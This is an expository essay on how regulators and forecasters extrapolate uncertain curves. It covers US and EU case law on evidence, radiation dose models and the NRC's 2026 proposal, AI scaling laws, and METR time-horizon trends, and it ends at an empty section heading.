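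A court that reviews a regulation usually asks whether it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The U.S. Supreme Court explained this standard in two decisions in June 1983. The first was *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once sealed in a permanent repository, would never escape, though no such repository existed. The NRC admitted that water might get in and carry radioactive material out, and described the evidence that it would find a suitable site as "tentative but favorable".

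The Court upheld the assumption. The NRC had disclosed the uncertainty and used the assumption only for a limited purpose. It had also offset it with a pessimistic assumption in the same table, that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository closed. The judges had to check that the agency had considered the relevant factors and drawn a rational connection between the facts and its choice. Ballotpedia quotes the Court as saying that judges should be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

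Later that month the Court showed that deference has limits. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had canceled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It had expected carmakers to install airbags in about 60% of new cars, but they now planned to meet the rule almost entirely with automatic belts that owners could detach, so the agency decided it could no longer predict a safety benefit. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Court held the cancellation arbitrary because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. It also said that an agency cannot justify a decision just by citing "substantial uncertainty". The agency must explain why the uncertain evidence leads to its choice, whether it is adopting a rule or repealing one.

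A statute may require more evidence than an extrapolation provides. Davis observes in *The "Shotgun Wedding" of Science and Law* that Congress wrote several environmental laws of the 1970s to let agencies act on findings at the edge of current science. The workplace safety law turned out to be stricter. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had evidence of leukemia at much higher exposures, and reasoned that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in the *Benzene* case of 1980. According to the leading opinion, OSHA first had to find a "significant risk" at existing exposures.

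That opinion did not require certainty. It suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly be insignificant and that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. It also allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions about carcinogens if reputable scientific thought supported them, even at the risk of overprotection. This comes close to writing inductive risk into law. The original rule had lacked a necessary estimate of the size of the risk. OSHA produced a numerical estimate from studies of exposed workers and in 1987 adopted the same limit of 1 part per million.

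Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, but they still review its factual findings and predictions deferentially. An agency therefore has more freedom in making a forecast than in deciding what kind of forecast the law requires.

### Precaution in the European Union

European Union law lets regulators act on weaker evidence than the *Benzene* opinion required. Under the precautionary principle, they may take protective measures before scientists have established whether a risk is real or how serious it is. The main judgment on how much evidence they need is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002).

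In 1998 the EU's Council banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related human medicines less effective, although its scientific advisory committee had found no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, which made the drug, challenged the ban.

The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban, although it ruled that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture that science has not verified. Under the ruling, regulators do not have to wait until harm occurs, and they may depart from their advisers if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The Council had evidence that resistance could spread in this way, although nobody had shown how often it would. By this standard, a measured trend is probably more than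 hypothetical if it is heading toward a level known to be harmful, but it may not be if the harm at that level is only conjecture, even if the curve fits the data well.

Critics object that precaution can count against every option, since a ban has risks too. Banning a farm antibiotic, for example, may leave more animals sick. The European Commission's 2000 guidance partly answers this objection by requiring regulators to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, keep measures proportionate, and review them as new data arrive. The duty to review makes a measure more reversible, and in the earlier example greater reversibility lowered the threshold from 17% to 5%.

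### Radiation: a disputed curve in use

Radiation regulators have relied for decades on an extrapolated curve whose shape scientists still dispute. The *linear no-threshold model* assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to dose, all the way down to zero. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, whose risk is roughly proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. (The rem is the American unit of radiation dose. People in the United States receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources, and the limit for workers is 5 rem a year.)

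Below 10 rem, the effect of radiation is too small to detect against the roughly 20% of Americans who die of solid cancers anyway. The table assumes a linear risk of 5% per 100 rem, close to the figure in international guidance. It shows how many people would be needed in an exposed group, and in an unexposed group of the same size, for the expected difference between them to just reach the usual threshold of statistical significance.

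| Dose | Extra cancer deaths per 100,000 people | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rem | 5,000 | About 500 |
| 10 rem | 500 | About 50,000 |
| 1 rem | 50 | About 5 million |

Detecting the effect of a dose one-tenth as large requires a study with 100 times as many people. Even a study of that size could mislead, because a slight difference in smoking between the groups would have a much larger effect than 1 rem. Several curves therefore fit the high-dose data but differ at low doses. Cells repair some DNA damage, so the true curve may be shallower at low doses, or flat below some threshold. A minority of scientists believe small doses are beneficial.

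When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last overhauled its radiation rules, in 1991, it acknowledged that science had not firmly established the effects of very low doses. It adopted the linear model as a matter of policy because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold. In 2015 it received three petitions to abandon the model. The requests included doubling the dose limit for workers. The NRC rejected the petitions in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021).

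In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider. According to the American Institute of Physics, the executive order said that the model and the safety principle based on it "lack sound scientific basis". That principle, known as ALARA, requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits.

In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed what the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the most significant revision of its radiation protection rules since 1991. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* keeps the linear dose model as the best available basis for the NRC's standards. It states that there is no scientific consensus on a threshold, and cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. But it would drop ALARA, the requirement to keep doses "as low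 as reasonably achievable", and instead require operators to take specified precautions as doses rise past set levels.

The NRC's proposal treats the linear model as enough evidence for dose limits, but not for a duty to keep reducing tiny doses. The NRC argues that this duty has led operators to spend too much for too little benefit. The Union of Concerned Scientists replies in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the NRC has confirmed the science but abandoned the protection that follows from it.

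The cost rule helps separate the issues. At 5% per 100 rem, sparing one person 1 rem prevents 0.0005 expected deaths. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly the value that American agencies use, the reduction is worth $5,000. A regulator who thought there was an even chance that such doses do no harm would still pay $2,500. An operator who spends $20,000 on the same reduction is spending too much even if the linear model is right. The NRC reports that operators' own spending benchmarks generally exceed its official value by a wide margin, which supports its complaint about ALARA in practice. But this overspending is at least as strong an argument for capping what operators must spend per rem as for dropping the duty to reduce doses.

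McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that the proposal would keep the dose limits but make them more flexible. Some workers could exceed an annual limit if their total over several years stayed within bounds, and operators could apply for higher limits for the public. The Department of Energy, which runs its own nuclear sites, had already dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July the NRC expected to finish its rule within months, and ALARA remains in its regulations until then.

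## AI scaling laws: what training compute predicts

Radiation regulators extend a curve from large doses, where scientists can measure the effect, down to small ones. AI developers extend a curve in the other direction, from small training runs to ones so expensive that they can afford only one attempt. Developers know a model's planned training compute before they start, so compute could also give regulators an early warning. But compute predicts how well a model will predict text more reliably than it predicts what the model can do, which is what regulators care about.

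### Loss and the power law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the actual next token a probability *p*, its *loss* on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.3. Developers average the loss over a large body of text, and a lower average means better prediction.

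*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law when models get larger, train on more text or use more compute. In the paper's fit, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting amount. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero, but their formula had no term for this.

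The formula in general use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models at DeepMind:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next word. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6*ND*.

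The table uses constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024): *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The first row is Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions. The other rows divide the extra compute equally between model size and training data.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
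|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Increasing training compute tenfold removes about a third of the loss above the irreducible loss *E*, but lowers the total loss by only 2.7%. The formula does not predict whether a 2.7% improvement in predicting text makes a model slightly or much better at chemistry.

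### A smooth fit that gave bad advice

Kaplan and colleagues also used their curves to work out how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. They advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers built very large models, including GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Gopher with 280 billion, and trained these two on about 300 billion tokens each.

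Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and beat it on a wide range of tasks. By the formula above, a model with a better balance of size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

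The earlier advice went wrong partly because of the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step of training. Developers lower it gradually, and the final loss is lowest when this schedule ends at the same time as the data. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and treated the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. That loss was higher than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached, which distorted the comparison between adding data and adding parameters. Most of their models were also very small. Their curves described their own runs but didn't show what developers could achieve with a different schedule.

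Hoffmann and colleagues also made an error in fitting one of their formulas. They estimated the best ratio of training tokens to parameters in three ways. Two methods supported a ratio of about 20, which they used for Chinchilla, but the third, a fitted formula, implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The original fit had also produced an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula gives a ratio of about 20, in line with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this ratio holds up when researchers deliberately perturb the analysis.

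Many developers now ignore the ratio, because a small model is cheaper to run after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter. The formula gives it a loss of 2.02, worse than Chinchilla's, even though its training used about 22% more compute. Its actual loss also depends on its data and design, but the example shows that compute alone does not determine even the loss.

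### How far the curve can be extended

Scaling laws can accurately predict the loss of models trained with far more compute than those used to fit them. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to particle-physics models trained with less than 10^19 operations, then predicted the loss of five larger models. All five predictions were within 1% of the actual loss, even for a model trained with 113 times the largest compute used in the fit.

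A 1% error in loss can still mean a large error in compute because the curve is so flat. At Chinchilla's scale, lowering the loss by 1% takes about twice the compute. At 100 times that scale, it takes about six times the compute.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for curves that fit each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the curve the standard procedure found. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread came from poor optimization by the standard procedure. But on an artificial data set, two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the minimum still gave estimates that differed 75-fold.

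Estimating *E*, the irreducible loss, poses the same problem as estimating the ceiling that separates a logistic curve from an exponential. Hoffmann and colleagues put *E* at 1.69, while Besiroglu and colleagues put it at 1.82 using many of the same runs. The gap of 0.12 is larger than the reducible loss at ten times Chinchilla's compute. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that fitting choices can change a study's conclusions and that researchers often fail to report them.

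A developer checking whether a large training run is on track may need only the expected loss, which scaling laws can predict well. Predicting how much compute a model would need to reach a given loss is much harder.

### From loss to performance on tasks

Loss predicts abilities best when models are trained on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes research in which models with equal loss had similar abilities, even when they differed in size and design, as long as they shared training data. Competing companies use different data, so this result is more useful to a company comparing its own models than to a regulator comparing models from several companies.

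Even in controlled experiments, performance on many tasks does not follow a simple curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

Results also depended on the experimental setup. On a test of conversational question answering, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets seemed better. A test of common sense showed an irregular pattern in one study and a clean trend in another. Some irregularities came from the experiments themselves, as with one task that seemed to have no trend until the models covered a wider range of losses. The 39% is therefore a reason for caution about current methods,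 and the true share of predictable tasks may be higher.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites multiple-choice scoring as one reason task performance has been hard to forecast from scale. A larger model might raise the probability of the correct answer from 30% to 40%, but raise that of a wrong answer from 25% to 45%. Its loss on the correct answer would improve, but it would now choose the wrong one.

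In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a model can score after developers have refined it, given the compute used for its initial training. They used thousands of open models to fit an S-curve intended to lie above 98% of scores at each level of compute, then checked it against models from the next period, usually three months. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98%. Mathematics scores kept rising at the same level of compute.

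This is good evidence that some relationships last for a few months. Averaged over all six tests, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a forecast that ignored compute. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately compared only models within the range of compute that the curve covered, so they did not test extrapolation to larger models. An error of two points can also mean that twice as many models exceed the curve as intended.

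### Abrupt abilities and rare behavior

Researchers call an ability *emergent* if small models show almost no sign of it and larger ones suddenly do well. Jason Wei and colleagues listed many examples in 2022. The next year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that scoring rules create many of these jumps. For example, if a model must get ten tokens in a row right to earn any credit, and its chance of success is the same and independent for each token, raising that chance from 50% to 90% raises its chance of earning credit from about 0.1% to 35%.

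| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Scores that count only complete answers stay near zero until each token is about 80% reliable, then rise rapidly. Per-token reliability improves steadily, so an evaluator who measures it can forecast that rise. The rise still matters to a regulator because an attacker who needs ten steps to work gets little from a model that usually fails at least one of them.

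Some jumps in ability remain even with better measures. Lourie and colleagues cite research in which some improvements remained "stubbornly emergent", and *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a dangerous ability will develop gradually, or that a test on small models would reveal it.

Another difficulty is that testers may never see rare behavior. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of catching it, but 100 million prompts from users would produce about 100 such answers. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to forecast these cases. They estimated the probability of a harmful response to each test prompt, even when the model did not give one, and used the statistics of extreme values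 to project how the highest probability grows with more prompts. They reported useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The method assumes that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts. Because it extrapolates from a small test to wide use of one finished model, it cannot predict how a larger model will behave.

### Why might loss follow a power law?

One explanation, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, is that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the most commonly needed. Suppose the first skill matters for 1/2 of predictions, the second for 1/6, the third for 1/12, and skill number *k* for 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)). A model with the first *n* skills then fails on 1/(*n* + 1) of predictions, which is close to a power law. With nine skills it fails on 10%, and with 99 on 1%. The failure rate falls smoothly even if the model learns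 each skill abruptly, so a smooth loss curve is compatible with sudden new abilities.

Another explanation compares training to filling in a map. A larger model can represent more points, but if the data vary in many dimensions, even ten times as many points are only slightly closer together. The error therefore shrinks slowly, as a power of model size.

Both explanations give a reason to expect a power law, but they are incomplete. They depend on the data having a certain structure, and researchers still have to fit the constants to training runs. They do not predict which dangerous skill comes next or what a new training method would do. Lourie and colleagues call for a theory that would also explain why scaling is sometimes unpredictable.

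The evidence that compute causes lower loss is stronger than the evidence that production causes lower costs under Wright's law, because researchers deliberately intervene. They choose each model's size and amount of training data, train it and measure the result. Across many such interventions, the relationship has held when compute changed and the rest of the training recipe stayed the same.

### Better methods move the curve

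Developers keep changing the recipe, and algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute they need to reach the same result. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and assumed that

score = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, each trained with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

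The estimate is very uncertain. The three families, with four models each, gave yearly gains of about 5, 4 and 20 times, and the full range was 1 to 50 times. Ho and colleagues distrust the highest figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also had too little data to test whether new methods help large and small models equally. The table shows what the range implies for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

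| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 50 times | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

At the central estimate, a fixed legal compute threshold would miss models with that capability within a year. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 operations.

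Some of the progress comes after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, developers then reward it for results such as correct solutions or working code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives pretraining losses for several OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's capability index. (Laboratories measure loss on their own text, so these figures are not comparable with the losses above.)

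| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both o1 and o3. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, still considers loss central to understanding progress. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now at Anthropic, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But Kaplan (2026) points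 out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Loss may therefore track progress between generations fairly well but miss large differences between models with similar pretraining.

Performance also depends on how much computation a model uses when it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to letting models work through intermediate steps. Repeated attempts can also help. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a program can recognize a correct solution, 20 attempts raise the chance of success to 88%. Regulators can't tell from a model's training compute how many attempts a user will pay for.

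## AI capability trends over time

Because training compute is an incomplete guide to what AI systems can do, researchers also test the systems directly and plot the results against release dates. METR's time horizons, the best-known example, have grown exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024, so most recent forecasts of AI progress have been too low. The evidence for the growth rate is much stronger than the evidence for any particular system's time horizon.

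### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, and the version it released in January 2026 has 228. Each task has written instructions, such as a request to train a classifier, and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. METR pays software engineers to attempt the tasks and times them. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempt each task, and that METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's "human time" is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate.

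Each AI system then attempts the same tasks several times without help. METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time in minutes, α is higher for more capable systems, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). For example, if α is 3 and β is 0.5, the horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. The same system has a 73% chance of completing a 16-minute task and a 27% chance of completing one that takes a little over four hours. Its 80% horizon is about nine minutes.

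Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading systems against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and draws a straight line through them. The slope gives the doubling time.

A time horizon is the amount of human labor an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate, according to one of the original work's main authors, writing for METR. People often misread it as how long the system can work alone, but AI systems are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve.

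### From seven months to less than four

METR's first chart, in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 revision, notes that METR had already suggested that the doubling time since 2024 was three to five months, but based on only six data points.

For the January revision, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives these doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR published them:

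| Systems released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the top row match partly because METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest systems instead of retesting them. For systems released since 2023, the doubling time fell by a fifth, mostly because the tasks had changed. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the difficulty of the new tasks probably follows a slightly different distribution. The old and new task sets share 155 tasks, so the results are not independent replications, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out.

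METR last added a system to this chart in May 2026. On November 20 it published a new version with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if they double every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* had forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly. The November figure shows no clear slowdown, although the change of tasks would make a small slowdown hard to detect.

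### The forecasting record

Someone forecasting in March 2025 could have started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, which METR estimates has a time horizon of about one hour. The table extrapolates from there at the long-run rate and at the faster rate METR had tentatively suggested.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's later estimate for a leading system |
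|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | About 12 hours (5.3–66) |

The seven-month forecast falls below METR's interval on both dates, and the four-month forecast falls inside it. METR had also used the seven-month trend to project a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the 12-hour estimate is right and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 167 hours in spring 2027.

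Some forecasts for 2025 were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had found "reasonably compelling" arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August of that year. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last. In the replies to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader noted that the scenario's curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. A METR researcher later gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, released that November.

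By early 2026, cautious forecasts looked too low. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The best system at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the prediction much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had since been released, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Extrapolating from that estimate with a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 80 hours by December, twice Cotra's original 80th percentile, though the starting point is very uncertain.

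Whether a simple trend was more accurate than Cotra's expert forecast depends on which years the trend is fitted to. Her forecast was slightly closer than the long-run trend, though both were too low. A trend fitted only to systems released since 2024 would have given about 60 hours, which was probably closer. Cotra knew about the faster recent growth but considered it ambiguous, which was reasonable enough given how few systems it covered.

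In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored a wider range of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Over 18 months, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI systems reached 94% by September.

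This is good evidence that people underestimate fast growth, as they did with the duckweed, but weaker evidence about whose forecasts to trust next. The outcomes all come from one period when progress sped up, which favored anyone who habitually makes aggressive forecasts. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to make such forecasts.

Superforecasters also underestimated revenue, according to Todd's scorecard. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, helps explain the error. Combined revenue at leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped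 up as Anthropic's share increased, without either company needing to grow faster. A forecaster who extrapolated each company's revenue separately would have expected this acceleration.

### Why the slope is firmer than the level

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's list of limits says its author has "no idea" whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The estimate also depends on whom METR times and how it averages their times. An ordinary average would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean, and top engineers at AI companies would finish faster than the people METR timed.

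*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's time horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. METR ignores failed human attempts, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR had consistently timed unusually fast or slow people, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

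Because the chart's scale is logarithmic, overstating every human time by the same factor raises every point by the same distance and leaves the line's slope unchanged. A 2.3-fold error equals 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it shifts the date on which horizons reach a given length by a little over four months. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR assigned stronger engineers to harder tasks, which would cause such an error.

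Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as the time they take humans increases. They re-estimated the relationship without that assumption, using the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty was nearly the same for tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase on METR's chart. Their curve predicted results on tasks withheld from the fit better than METR's did, and it put the horizon estimates for some older systems outside METR's 95% intervals.

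The reanalysis did not contradict the exponential trend. Its plot of each system's estimated ability, without conversion to human time, was almost identical to METR's chart apart from the units. METR may therefore have measured software ability well but slightly mislabeled the chart's axis.

Their data also show what a 50% success rate means. If the runs were independent, METR's curves imply that a system would get the same result on every attempt at a task about 60% of the time. The observed figure was 83%. So a system with a one-hour horizon tends to succeed consistently at some one-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. Retrying a task will therefore help less than it would if attempts were independent.

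### The ceiling of the task set

If an AI system completes nearly every task in METR's set, METR cannot tell how much longer a task would have to be for the system to fail half the time. This had become a practical problem by February 2026. The set contained 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. That is why the interval for the task length at which it would fail half the time extended up to 66 hours.

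Small methodological decisions have large effects near the test's ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the fitting procedure that cut the estimated time horizons of recent systems by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. An error that affects recent systems more than earlier ones changes the slope of the trend. The long tasks also have the weakest human data, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

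Adding longer tasks raises the ceiling but requires assuming that difficulty keeps rising with human time in the same way. The original set extends to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why this pattern should continue beyond that. There may be more flat stretches, where horizons would jump without much improvement in ability, or steep ones, where horizons would stall. Cotra doubts that very long tasks are a distinct kind of work. People usually divide a year-long software project into pieces of a few weeks, so a system that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of almost any length.

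High reliability is even harder to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. Regulators often care about that level of reliability, but the data needed to measure it do not exist.

### Four curves through the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of growth to the January 2026 data and found that all four fit about equally well. In one, horizons double at a constant rate. In two others, which it calls quadratic and power-law, the doubling time shrinks. In the fourth, ability levels off.

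| Growth in time horizons | Average forecast for one month | Average forecast for 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power-law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Leveling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The three curves that keep rising give dates for a one-month horizon that differ by ten months. Their dates for a 125-year horizon, which some forecasters treat as a sign that AI could replace human programmers, differ by two and a half years. The data do not rule out the leveling curve, which never reaches 125 years. METR's list of limits includes a more extreme example from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In that group's model, one number sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling is, and changing it can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028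 to 2050.

The same reanalysis claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones lower the average success rate. METR researchers replied that their curves already include this variation, since they fit the curves to all the tasks at each length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. The disagreement may come from the tasks that nobody has timed, whose lengths are expert estimates. In one informal comparison that the statistician recalled, only 60% of such estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. An analyst who treats those errors as real differences in difficulty will underestimate AI's reliability.

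### Tasks that need judgment

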